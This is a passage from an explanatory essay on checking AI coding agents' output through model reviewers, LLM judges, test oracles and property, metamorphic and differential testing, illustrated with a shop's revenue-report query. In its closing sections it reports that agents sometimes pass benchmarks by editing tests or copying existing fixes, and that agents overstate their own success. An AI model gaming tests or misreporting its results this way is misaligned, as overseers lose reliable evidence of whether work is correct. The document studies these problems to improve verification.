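| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude's review raised the pass rate of Codex's drafts by 18 points, but the reviewed programs still passed slightly less often than those Claude wrote alone. A reviewer that returns a whole program can ignore the draft and solve the problem itself, which would produce similar figures. Codex also gained 13 points by reviewing its own drafts.

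The table has too few failures in Claude's drafts to separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from that of its independence. If only independence mattered, each model would fix more of the other's failures than of its own, whereas if only ability mattered, the better reviewer would fix more of both. Claude fixed more of Codex's failures than Codex did, which fits either explanation. Claude's own drafts could help decide between them, but only ten failed, and each reviewer fixed three. Xiang and colleagues accept that they can't separate the direction of review from the gap in ability. The clearest result is the harm in the third row, where Codex broke 13 working programs while fixing three. In one case it replaced a correct running-median method with one that failed.

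A reviewer that could only accept or reject would have broken nothing, though it might have rejected the same 13 programs.

### A different reviewer and an outside reference

All these reviewers could work out what the program was supposed to do, from the problem statement or from general knowledge. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on what happens when reviewers can't. Each experiment used five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. Models reviewed each function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman ran prepared scenarios, which are executable examples in the form "given this, when that happens, then expect this".

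In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year error, and Claude found every one in every run. In the second, each bug broke a convention of some trade. Claude seemed to do well at first, but Zietsman noticed that the comments in the code stated the conventions. After he replaced them with neutral descriptions, Claude still found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a function that interpolated interest rates in a straight line where bond markets use logarithms. Each time, it flagged the sorting of the data instead and judged the calculation correct.

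The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, Gemini, and Amazon Q, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the five functions calculated the fuel that an aircraft must hold in reserve. The rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the code swapped them. Gemini caught the error in all five runs, and the other three reviewers never did. Claude gave the reversed figures as the official rule each time. Another function checked the order of diagnosis codes on a medical record. Codes for the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis, but the function allowed it, and the four reviewers missed this in all twenty of their runs.

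The prepared scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were. This isn't a fair measure of scenarios in general, because a team writing them before the code exists has to think of the right cases without that knowledge. The experiments also provide no false alarm rate, because every function contained a bug.

A different reviewer has its own belief about what the rule is, while an outside reference states the rule. In the fuel case, a majority vote would have passed the code by three to one, and Gemini's objection would have helped only if it had led someone to look up the rule. In the diagnosis case, no reviewer disagreed, and only a copy of the coding guidelines could have exposed the bug. The shop's rules about New York time and refunds are even harder for a model to know, because they are private decisions that appear in no training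 data.

A reference can be as simple as a comment in the code, which was enough in Zietsman's second experiment. But a comment that the agent wrote from its own misreading would have misled a reviewer, because the code would have matched the comment.

How much a reference helps also depends on the fault. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% with the original request and 32.1% without it. Many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions that a reader could spot from the text alone. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 37% of the false passes examined were bugs that the model overlooked, and 32% came from missing context about the surrounding code. More information could have helped with the second group but not obviously with the first.

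A check can also lose its independence from the reference by accident. In Zietsman's first run with Gemini, the tool found the experiment's specification files on the computer and read them before answering, so he had to repeat the run in a sandbox. An unused import in another function revealed part of the answer, and when he removed it, Amazon Q's detections fell from five out of five to two.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

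Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct and a faulty solution for more than 700 small programming tasks and asked five models whether each solution met its requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 184 of the correct solutions (36%) when it only had to answer yes or no, and 451 (88%) when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the second prompt, the number of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Across all models, nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct solutions claimed that the logic was wrong, usually without an input that would prove it, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had made up.

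The models in that study are old, but some newer ones still reject correct code. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. These eleven also rejected between 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 59% (GPT-4.1) of the correct modules. GPT-5.4 rejected 29%. If 20 of every 100 modules were faulty, it would reject about 19 faulty modules and 23 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. Models also rejected some faulty modules for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

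Asking for an explanation doesn't always make a model's verdicts worse, and can improve them if the explanation comes first. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asked for the verdict first and a justification afterwards. Mahmud varied the order, and three of the weaker models became 11 to 16 points more accurate when they had to trace the logic before giving a verdict. Telling them to trace it afterwards didn't help. In 15 cases, a model gave its verdict, worked through the code and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation.

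For each of three models, Mahmud took a majority vote over that model's five answers. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly compared with a single review, because all five answers agreed on more than 90% of modules. A vote among models from three companies reached 97.4% accuracy, the same as the best single model.

Mahmud also compared real and planted faults in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Song and Zietsman both used planted faults, so their reviewers may catch a smaller share of an agent's own mistakes than they caught in those tests.

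The balance between misses and false alarms can be very different when capable agents write the code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a web framework. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels marked 55 as wrong. The reviewers accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong changes at low effort, and between 45% and 51% at high effort. False alarms were rare, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes.

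These conditional miss rates are more than ten times those of most reviewers in Mahmud's study, though the two sets of faults are hardly comparable. The Django changes had already passed one round of testing, which removes the easier faults. The reviewers also had instructions to reject only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written issue may not have required the behaviour the strict test checked, so some of the apparent misses were probably reasonable decisions.

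In an exploratory analysis, Shen and colleagues tested how much of the official fix Opus could write from memory when given only the issue. The more of the fix Opus recalled, the more wrong changes it tended to accept as a reviewer. The agents may have seen the same fixes in training and written changes that looked right because they resembled what Opus remembered, but this is a guess, and the pattern could have other causes.

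### Are the errors of stronger models harder to find?

Most of the faults in Mahmud's study came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly weak model by current standards, and most reviewers caught nearly all of them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers may not do as well when a stronger model wrote the work. They had fifteen models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and judge the answers. To keep the difficulty equal, they compared wrong answers only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

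In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, which the judge could notice. Strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it. A revenue query and a test that both define months in UTC are consistent in the same way. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared training might explain some of that drop. But nearly all the judges, including those from other companies, showed the same pattern.

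The best evidence for code comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Li took 35 public sets of results from one coding tool running different models and settings, and asked three model judges whether changes made for 250 software issues were correct. The stronger the agent, the more often the judges accepted its changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, even after Li controlled for which issues the changes addressed. Eight configurations of a second coding tool showed the same association, but this follow-up used the same issues and judges. The benchmark's tests are also imperfect. If strong agents more often write valid solutions that an overly strict test rejects, some of the judges' apparent errors are correct judgements.

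Even so, a conditional miss rate measured on one agent may be wrong for its successor. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an old agent's correct work and 40% of its faulty work, and the old agent succeeds 55% of the time. The judge accepts 67.5% of that agent's work overall. The new agent succeeds 60% of the time, but its faults are harder to see. The judge still accepts 90% of the correct work but now accepts half of the faulty work, so overall acceptance rises to 74%. That is an increase of 6.5 points, close to the true 5-point improvement in the agent's success rate.

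The usual way to correct such a score is to subtract the judge's false pass rate and divide by the difference between its two acceptance rates. With the old agent's rates, that gives (0.74 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 68% for the new agent, an apparent improvement of 13 points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the error from using an outdated miss rate. In Li's data on real agents, such corrections increased the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

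## Behavioural tests and where their expected results come from

A behavioural test runs the software, so its result doesn't depend on whether the code looks tidy or familiar, which can sway a reviewer. Somebody still has to choose the expected result, and that choice can reflect the agent's misunderstanding.

### The parts of a test

A test has five parts, marked here in the comments of a Python test for the revenue report.

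```python
def test_late_order_counts_in_march():
    use_empty_test_database()                         # setup
    add_order(customer=7, amount=50,
              placed_at="2026-03-31T20:30:00-04:00")  # input
    report = net_revenue(customer=7)                  # run
    observed = report.get("2026-03", 0)               # observed result
    assert observed == 50                             # expected result: 50
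```

The last line fails the test unless the observed result is 50. The `-04:00` in the input is New York's UTC offset on that date, so the order's timestamp refers to the same moment on any machine.

The agent's own test missed fault B because it used an order from the middle of the month. A test that checked revenue for the whole year would also miss the fault, because the total would be 50 even with the order in the wrong month. If the test's writer believed that months follow UTC, the expected result for March would be 0, and the faulty report would pass.

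The first four parts are mostly routine work. The fifth needs an oracle, and for many programs nobody knows the right answer in advance or could work it out with reasonable effort. Testers call this the oracle problem. Anyone can calculate the March total for one customer with two orders, but no one will add up two million orders by hand, and a second program that added them up could have faults of its own. Testers therefore use small cases with known answers, check a general property of the output, or compare two runs.

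### Seven sources of an expected result

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models wrote oracles or served as oracles themselves. It sorts the studies by what a person would cite to defend the oracle's verdict.

| Main source of the expected result | Studies | Example from the revenue report |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 35 | The shop asked for months in New York time |
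| The code under test or its existing tests | 17 | The new query returns 235, so the test expects 235 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | The model assumes that months follow UTC |
| A person's judgement | 7 | An accountant looks at the March figure and approves it |
| A separate program | 5 | The shop's accounting package gives 135 |
| An earlier version of the software | 2 | The old report gave 135 for the same orders |
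| Crashes or malformed output | 0 | The report finishes without an error |

A test based on a specification can expose a misreading only if the specification covers the point that was misread. A test based on the new code will pass despite any fault already in that code, so it can only detect later changes. Comparing the code with an earlier version helps catch fault D. If the shop already had a test in which one user asks for another customer's data and is refused, that test would fail when the agent deleted the permission lines. But this method would also preserve any old fault and flag changes that the shop wanted.

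Comparing a program with a separate one reveals where the two behave differently, so the value of the comparison depends on how independently people developed the second program. Mughal and Bilal include designs in which a model writes several versions and the most common output becomes the expected result. They regard this as a weaker form of independence, and the circle mistake in the launch interceptor programs shows why. A person who supplies expected results may know unwritten rules, but is slow and can be misinformed. A model's general knowledge covers leap years but not a particular shop's accounting rules. Checking for crashes reveals neither fault A nor fault B. No study in the review relied mainly on crashes, though four used them as supporting evidence.

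A test's text doesn't show where its expected value came from. The 50 in `assert observed == 50` might come from the shop's request or from a run of the agent's program. In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle used no specification. A short comment giving the source of each expected value would let a reviewer see whether the test checks the code against anything independent of it.

Mughal and Bilal call their view of how far each source can be trusted a conceptual claim, not a measured result, and they accept that a bad specification can be worse than a well-tested reference program. Sorting the studies also took judgement, and the two rounds of classification agreed on the main source for 40 of the 48 studies that both included. The literature is little help in measuring how much the sources differ in trustworthiness, because 52 studies compared the model's oracles with known good ones, while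 only 13 planted faults to see whether the oracles caught them.

### Fault B under three tests

Suppose three people or models each write a test for the revenue report, and all happen to choose an order of 50 placed at 00:30 UTC on 1 April, which is 20:30 on 31 March in New York.

| What the test writer has | Expected result | Faulty report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for months in New York time | 50 in March | Fails the test | Passes |
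| The faulty query | 50 in April | Passes | Fails the test |
| A request for revenue "per month" | Probably 50 in April | Passes | Fails the test |

The first writer converts the time to New York time, expects the money in March and catches the fault. The second sees that the query groups orders by month without converting the time, concludes that months follow UTC, and writes a test that will fail when someone fixes the query.

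The third writer may be a different model or a person, with no access to the code or the agent's conversation. That independence doesn't help here, because the request never named a time zone. The writer might guess UTC, or might not think about time zones and pick an order from the middle of the month, in which case the test passes on both versions of the report. A guess of New York time would catch the fault, but it would still be a guess, like the agent's, so somebody has to ask the shop which time zone to use.

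Even the first writer's test can miss a faulty repair. A developer might subtract four hours from every UTC time, which works in March after the clocks have changed but not in winter, when New York is five hours behind. An order placed at 23:30 on 31 January in New York is at 04:30 UTC on 1 February. Subtracting four hours gives 00:30 on 1 February, so the report would put the order in February instead of January. A second test with that order would catch the error, and its expected result comes from the same sentence in the request.

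### Tests written with and without the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. They used five models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. The programming tasks came from three Python benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that often need outside libraries).

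To collect faulty programs, the researchers had each model attempt every task ten times and ran the resulting programs against the benchmark's own tests. They kept programs that returned a wrong answer at least once and dropped those that crashed. They also dropped any program that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any test would expose it. Where several faulty programs for a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so the collection consists of faults that are hard to find.

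The models then wrote tests under different conditions. In some, a new session contained only the task description, only the faulty program, or both. Another condition imitated ordinary work with an agent, where the model writes a program and is then asked for tests in the same conversation. For this condition, the researchers inserted the faulty program as the model's earlier reply, so that every condition covered the same faults. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. The models could repair tests that did not compile but could not revise tests that failed.

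Tests written from the task alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code in the same conversation. All five models did worse when they could see the code.

| Model | Loss when the code is added to the task | Loss when tests follow the code in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
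| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Giving the models the task description as well as the code did little to protect against the code's mistakes. Tests written from both had a detection rate only 1.9 points higher than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model.

The number of tests does not explain the gap. Claude Haiku wrote 4,374 tests from the task alone and 7,789 when it had the code and had to question and revise its first draft, but the larger suites detected fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, does not explain the gap either. Claude's coverage was 97.3% from the task alone and 97.4% in the conversation that included the code. A test can run every line of fault B's query and still have the wrong expected result, with the money in April.

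Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test's input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, whatever result the test expected. Tests written from the task alone often had the lowest rate, yet they detected the most faults, probably because their expected results were more accurate. The study did not examine the expected results directly.

Asking for more reasoning did not make tests written with the code in view as effective as tests written from the task alone. The researchers tried three methods: summarising the program first, reasoning step by step about what it should do, and answering verification questions about a draft of the tests. With these methods, average fault detection was still 13 to 16 points lower.

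On MBPP, tests written from the task alone also did better when the researchers removed details from the description, made its wording vaguer or altered its formatting. Their detection rate was 11 to 14 points higher than that of tests written from both the original description and the code. Konstantinou and colleagues go too far in concluding that the advantage holds regardless of the description's quality. A model can often infer what a vaguely worded textbook exercise requires, but it can't infer which time zone a particular shop uses.

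The benefit to a team is smaller than the difference between 25% and 14% suggests. Assume that 20% of the agent's work is faulty and that the tests raise no false alarms. The share of faulty work among pieces that pass is then

- 0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) = 15.8% for tests written from the task alone;
- 0.2 × 0.86 / (0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8) = 17.7% for tests written after the code.

With no tests, it would be 20%. Because the researchers selected hard faults, tests on ordinary work would probably catch more under both conditions, and the gap could be wider or narrower. The experiment used only faulty programs, so it didn't measure how often each kind of test would reject correct work. The tasks were short, self-contained functions, and the models were mostly small. Still, starting a new session and withholding the code takes very little effort, and every model in the study detected more faults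 that way.

### Regression tests that preserve faults

A regression test checks that existing behaviour has not changed by accident. Several tools generate these tests for each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), and most of these tools take the expected results from the new code. Charoosaei and colleagues studied what happens when that code is faulty, using 145 real pull requests to three large Python libraries: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

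They planted 60,780 small faults, such as a changed constant or a reversed comparison, one at a time. They discarded any fault that the project's own tests caught. Of the rest, they kept only those where a model that saw both the original and faulty code could write a test that distinguished the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the diff, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to revise the test until the test passed.

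| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The second row contains the fault-enforcing tests. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting. An ordinary call to the function therefore raised an error, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred.

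The usual rule for accepting generated tests explains part of the imbalance. Tools accept a test only if it passes on the current code, so they repair or discard a test that exposes a fault, as if the test were wrong. The first row contains tests only because the researchers kept those that were still failing after the six turns. The usual rule would leave only the second and third rows, and fault-enforcing tests would make up 21% of the accepted tests for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing generated test as a possible fault in the code.

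They then followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests. Between 83% and 91% still passed with their fault in place at the end, and nearly all the rest dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. This persistence isn't very surprising, because nobody in the simulation reviewed the tests or tried to repair the faults, and a test that matches faulty code keeps matching it until one of the two changes. The projects' own tests are better evidence of how long such a fault might escape notice. These tests later failed on 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

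The faults were artificial, and some were cruder than a real agent's mistakes. Stronger models might also notice more of them, but they can do little about them if they still have to produce a passing test.

### Expected results that move with the fault

A test that expects 235 will at least fail when someone repairs the revenue query, which may lead a developer to look at both. Some tests lack even that protection because they compute the expected result with the code under test. Suppose the shop's software has a function called `month_of`, which the report uses to assign orders to months, and a test uses it too:

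```python
assert report[month_of(order)] == order.amount
```

If `month_of` uses UTC, the reported and expected months for order 2 are both April. If someone corrects the function, both become March. No order will make this test expose the fault, so adding more inputs won't help.

In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) found tests like this in an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft waiting to land flies a racetrack-shaped holding pattern whose width is twice its turning radius, which varies with the square of its speed. One planted fault reduced the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the pattern to (200/230)² = 76% of its proper width. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning-radius function and the aircraft's wrong speed.

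The tests used the simulator's own function to calculate the expected width, and they also took the speed from the simulator. When Canedo stopped using the function, the tests caught one more of 46 planted faults. When he also took the speed from the published flying procedure, they caught another eight. A tester who copies a formula into a test can therefore believe the test is independent while still giving the formula a value from the faulty program.

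Canedo also did the reverse. He took a sound test of another part of the simulator and made its expected result depend on the code. The test then stopped catching 4 of the 19 faults in that experiment. He recorded his prediction before each change, which makes the results more convincing than a pattern found afterwards. However, they come from a single system, and he wrote both test suites himself.

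Under one published rule for spotting poor tests, expected results should be constants and never computed during the test. Canedo notes that a developer following this rule would undo Canedo's repair. Computing an expected result is harmless if everything used in the computation comes from outside the code under test. The constant 235, for example, would satisfy the rule but be worthless if the agent had copied it from the faulty report.

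### Do models overlook their own kind of mistake?

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* found that test suites built mainly from model-generated material missed human-written bugs much more often than model-written ones. The studies above might suggest the opposite, that models share blind spots and so their tests are most likely to miss bugs in model-written code.

One possible explanation is that model errors cluster, as the same study reported. If many faulty programs fail on the same few inputs, a test suite that includes those inputs catches them all, whereas catching scattered human mistakes takes many different inputs. The human bugs may also have been harder to trigger.

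In LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks that the study criticises, a model generates the test inputs and a correct program supplies the expected outputs. A model that misreads the problem may therefore choose poor inputs, but it can't make the expected outputs wrong. The inputs were often poor. Among solutions that passed LiveCodeBench's tests, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems failed the extensive tests on LeetCode, a programming site.

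When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, many of the tests were invalid, and the models' own programs passed them easily. On AtCoder contest problems, model-written programs did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones. Shared misunderstandings would produce this gap, but so would weak tests. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues is better evidence about the cause because it kept the model and the faults the same and changed only what the model could see. A team can't predict how well a test will work just from knowing that a model wrote both the test and the code. It has to know whether the particular misunderstanding affected the test's input or expected result.

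Writing more tests of the same kind brings diminishing returns. The same study offers an approximate formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that one test exposes a given fault and *ρ* the correlation between tests in whether they expose it. Then *n* tests do the work of about

*n*′ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, and the chance of catching the fault is at most about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*′. With *p* and *ρ* both at 0.1, ten tests count as about five and catch the fault 43% of the time. A hundred tests count as about nine and catch it 62% of the time. No number of such tests would raise the figure above 65%, whereas a hundred independent tests would almost certainly catch the fault.

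### When the test is wrong

A test writer can also invent a requirement. For example, a model testing the revenue report might require a customer with no orders in March to appear with a figure of 0. The shop never asked for that, and a report that omits such customers is correct. The false alarm takes time to investigate, and it can also change the report, because an agent will usually edit the code to make a failing test pass. The shop then gets a report based partly on rules that nobody chose. A writer who goes further beyond the examples in a request tests more behaviour but is more likely to invent a requirement.

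Researchers report oracles that reject correct behaviour less often than oracles too weak to catch faults. Of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review, 11 mention the first problem and 38 mention the second. Mughal and Bilal caution that how often researchers report a problem may not match how often it occurs.

People also write over-strict tests, as two audits of well-known coding benchmarks show. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model is given the written issue, and its change must pass hidden tests that came with the original human fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82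 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark), although three experts had reviewed every task before its release.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for a change to Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was not described in the issue. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues with a function. The benchmark's description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

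OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. The engineers identified overly weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, so some incomplete changes had been passing.

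Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro in their study of agents' overconfidence. Some changes they counted as failures may have been correct, and some they counted as successes may have been incomplete. But the agents' estimates exceeded their measured success by 34 to 55 points, and flawed tests are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

These flaws resemble those of tests generated from code. OpenAI explains that the original developers wrote their tests to confirm one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. Such tests worked well enough for people who could already see that change, but became unreliable when another author had only the written issue to work from.

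When a test and the code disagree, either can be wrong, and someone has to check the request to find out which. A test that nobody can trace to the request, an established rule or a deliberate decision shouldn't force a change in the code. Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests or copying an existing fix from a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models have copied fixes this way. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the tests or access finished solutions.

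## Tests that do not need the right answer in advance

Working out the correct March revenue for a customer with thousands of orders could take hours, but the revenue clearly shouldn't exceed the value of the orders. Testers use such partial knowledge to work around the oracle problem. Property-based testing checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Metamorphic testing changes an input and checks that the output responds as expected. Differential testing compares the outputs of two versions of a program on the same input. All three can expose fault A without anyone calculating 135, but they depend on choices that an agent can get wrong in the same way it got the code wrong.

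### Checking a rule on many inputs

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, described a testing tool for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property, which is a rule that must hold for every valid input, and can also write a generator, which produces random inputs. QuickCheck tries 100 inputs by default and prints any input that breaks the rule, known as a counterexample. For a program *f*, the property has the form

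for every input *x*: if *x* is valid, then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true.

Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, could test the revenue report like this:

```python
@given(orders_with_refunds())              # generator
def test_net_never_exceeds_gross(orders):
    load_into_test_database(orders, customer=7)
    net = sum(net_revenue(customer=7).values())
    gross = sum(order.amount for order in orders)
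    assert net <= gross                    # property
```

For the customer with orders of 100 and 50, the correct report gives 135 and passes. Under fault A, the report gives 235, which is more than the 150 the customer ordered, so the test fails.

A random counterexample may be much larger than this and hard to read, so the tool shrinks it. Suppose the test first fails on a customer with six orders and nine refunds. The tool removes an order and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the tool keeps the smaller customer, and if not, it puts the order back. It then tries removing refunds and lowering amounts in the same way. If all amounts are whole dollars of at least 1, it can reach one order of 3 with two refunds of 1, for which the faulty query returns 6 − 2 = 4. A developer who sees that example will soon suspect the second refund. Claessen and Hughes credit an early user, Andy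 Gill, with adding a search for smaller counterexamples. Libraries like Hypothesis now run such a search automatically.

The rule in this test is loose, so a report that ignored all refunds would return 150 and pass. Even fault A can pass if other refunds offset the error. Suppose order 2 had been for 200, with one refund of 100. The customer's orders would total 300 and the correct figure would be 185. The faulty query would return 400 − 115 = 285, which is still below 300.

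The generator matters as much as the rule. An agent that assumes one refund per order will probably write a generator that never produces two, and a million customers from that generator won't expose fault A. A generator can also miss a fault by chance. To catch fault B, the test would have to compare net and gross revenue for each New York month. Order 2 would then put 50 of net revenue in April, when gross orders were 0. But in 2026 only 52 hours fall between the end of a UTC month and the end of the same month in New York. If the generator picked order times at random across the year, 100 customers with one order each would have only a 45% chance of including an order in those hours. A tester who suspects a fault at the end of the month can generate more orders there. This wouldn't help if the test itself grouped gross orders by UTC month, as the test that used `month_of` did.

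Claessen and Hughes found that randomly generated tests can consist mostly of trivial cases. To test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, they generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Short lists are more likely to be sorted by chance, so 81 of the 100 tests used a list with at most one element. In a larger program, every property had passed, but more than 95% of the cases that met one condition were trivial. They fixed both tests by writing generators that produced suitable inputs directly. They found no faults in the larger program but did find mistakes in the properties they had written for it, so a failed property can be a false alarm.

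A property taken from the code is a weak check on that code. An agent that read the query containing Fault A might propose that net revenue equals the sum of the order amounts in the joined rows, minus the refunds. The faulty query satisfies that rule on every input, so the test would not detect the fault.

### Changing an input and comparing the results

A metamorphic test runs the program twice and checks whether the two results are related as expected. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it as a way to get more out of tests that had already passed. The tester derives a new input from an earlier input and its output, then predicts something about the new output.

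One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, *x* and *y*, in a network. On a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route is the shortest, but a tester can check two relations without knowing the right distance. If every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from *y* to *x* must equal the shortest distance from *x* to *y*. If the route passes through a point *v*, the shortest distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the route's length.

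Chen and colleagues advise testers to assume, even after a test passes, that the program is still faulty, and to ask what mistake the test could have missed. In their example, a program looks up numbers in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, but skips one number too many whenever it moves to the right-hand half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it still finds 25 in the right place, but looking up the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, exposes the fault.

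For the revenue report, suppose order 1 starts with a single refund of 15. The faulty query correctly returns 150 − 15 = 135. The test then replaces that refund with refunds of 10 and 5. The total refunded is the same, so the revenue must not change, but the faulty query now returns 235. The test also detects the fault for the customer whose other refund kept the looser rule from detecting it, because the result rises from 185 to 285.

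A relation can hold even when both answers are wrong. A report that ignores refunds gives 150 before and after the split, so it satisfies that relation. A second relation is that raising a refund by 5 must lower revenue by 5. Testing it would catch that mistake but miss fault A, because the faulty query subtracts each refund only once and its wrong figure of 235 would also fall by 5, to 230. An agent that assumed one refund per order could easily choose this second relation and never think of splitting a refund, so its test would be valid but unable to expose the agent's misunderstanding.

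Some relations require less knowledge than an expected result does. Changing the database's time zone setting should not change the revenue report. Under fault B, month boundaries depend on that setting, so switching it from UTC to New York time moves order 2 from April to March. The test fails even if its author doesn't know which time zone the shop uses. But if the agent had written UTC into the query, the setting would have no effect and the test would pass.

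### Comparing two versions

In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described how he and his colleagues tested C compilers at the computer company Digital. They generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and compared the results. They didn't have to predict each result, but the method took a lot of computing time. Any disagreement between the compilers was a possible fault, which a person then had to examine.

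Compilers can disagree without any of them being at fault, because the C standard leaves some results up to the compiler. When McKeeman's system found a difference, it generated the same program again with a check around each arithmetic operation. If a check caught something the standard doesn't define, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has, the system discarded the case.

With the revenue report, the result of the comparison depends on what the old report did.

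| Old report's figure for March | New report with fault A | Correct new report |
|---|---|---|
| 135 (correct) | 235, so they disagree | 135, so they agree |
| 235 (same faulty join) | 235, so they agree | 135, so they disagree |
| 150 (ignores refunds) | 235, so they disagree | 135, so they disagree |

Comparing the new report with the old one is a reliable check only if the old figure was right. If an agent copied the old report's query, it also copied any faulty join, so the two figures could match and both be wrong. If the old report ignored refunds, someone has to decide whether the shop wanted the new one to include them.

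Teams usually trust the old version because it has been running without complaints. For *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams compare a changed version of a system with an earlier one. About 70% used an earlier version that was already live or that the team had marked as good. A fault that affects few customers can survive in such a version for years. The engineers complained that the tests were slow and that some differences were just noise. They used the comparisons alongside smaller tests of individual functions.

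Many of these comparisons run on data sampled from live systems, which is an advantage over tests that an agent invents. The shop could run both reports on every customer it has ever had. If some had two refunds on one order, the comparison would include them even if nobody had thought of that case. The customers whose figures changed would also have something in common, which would help a developer find the cause.

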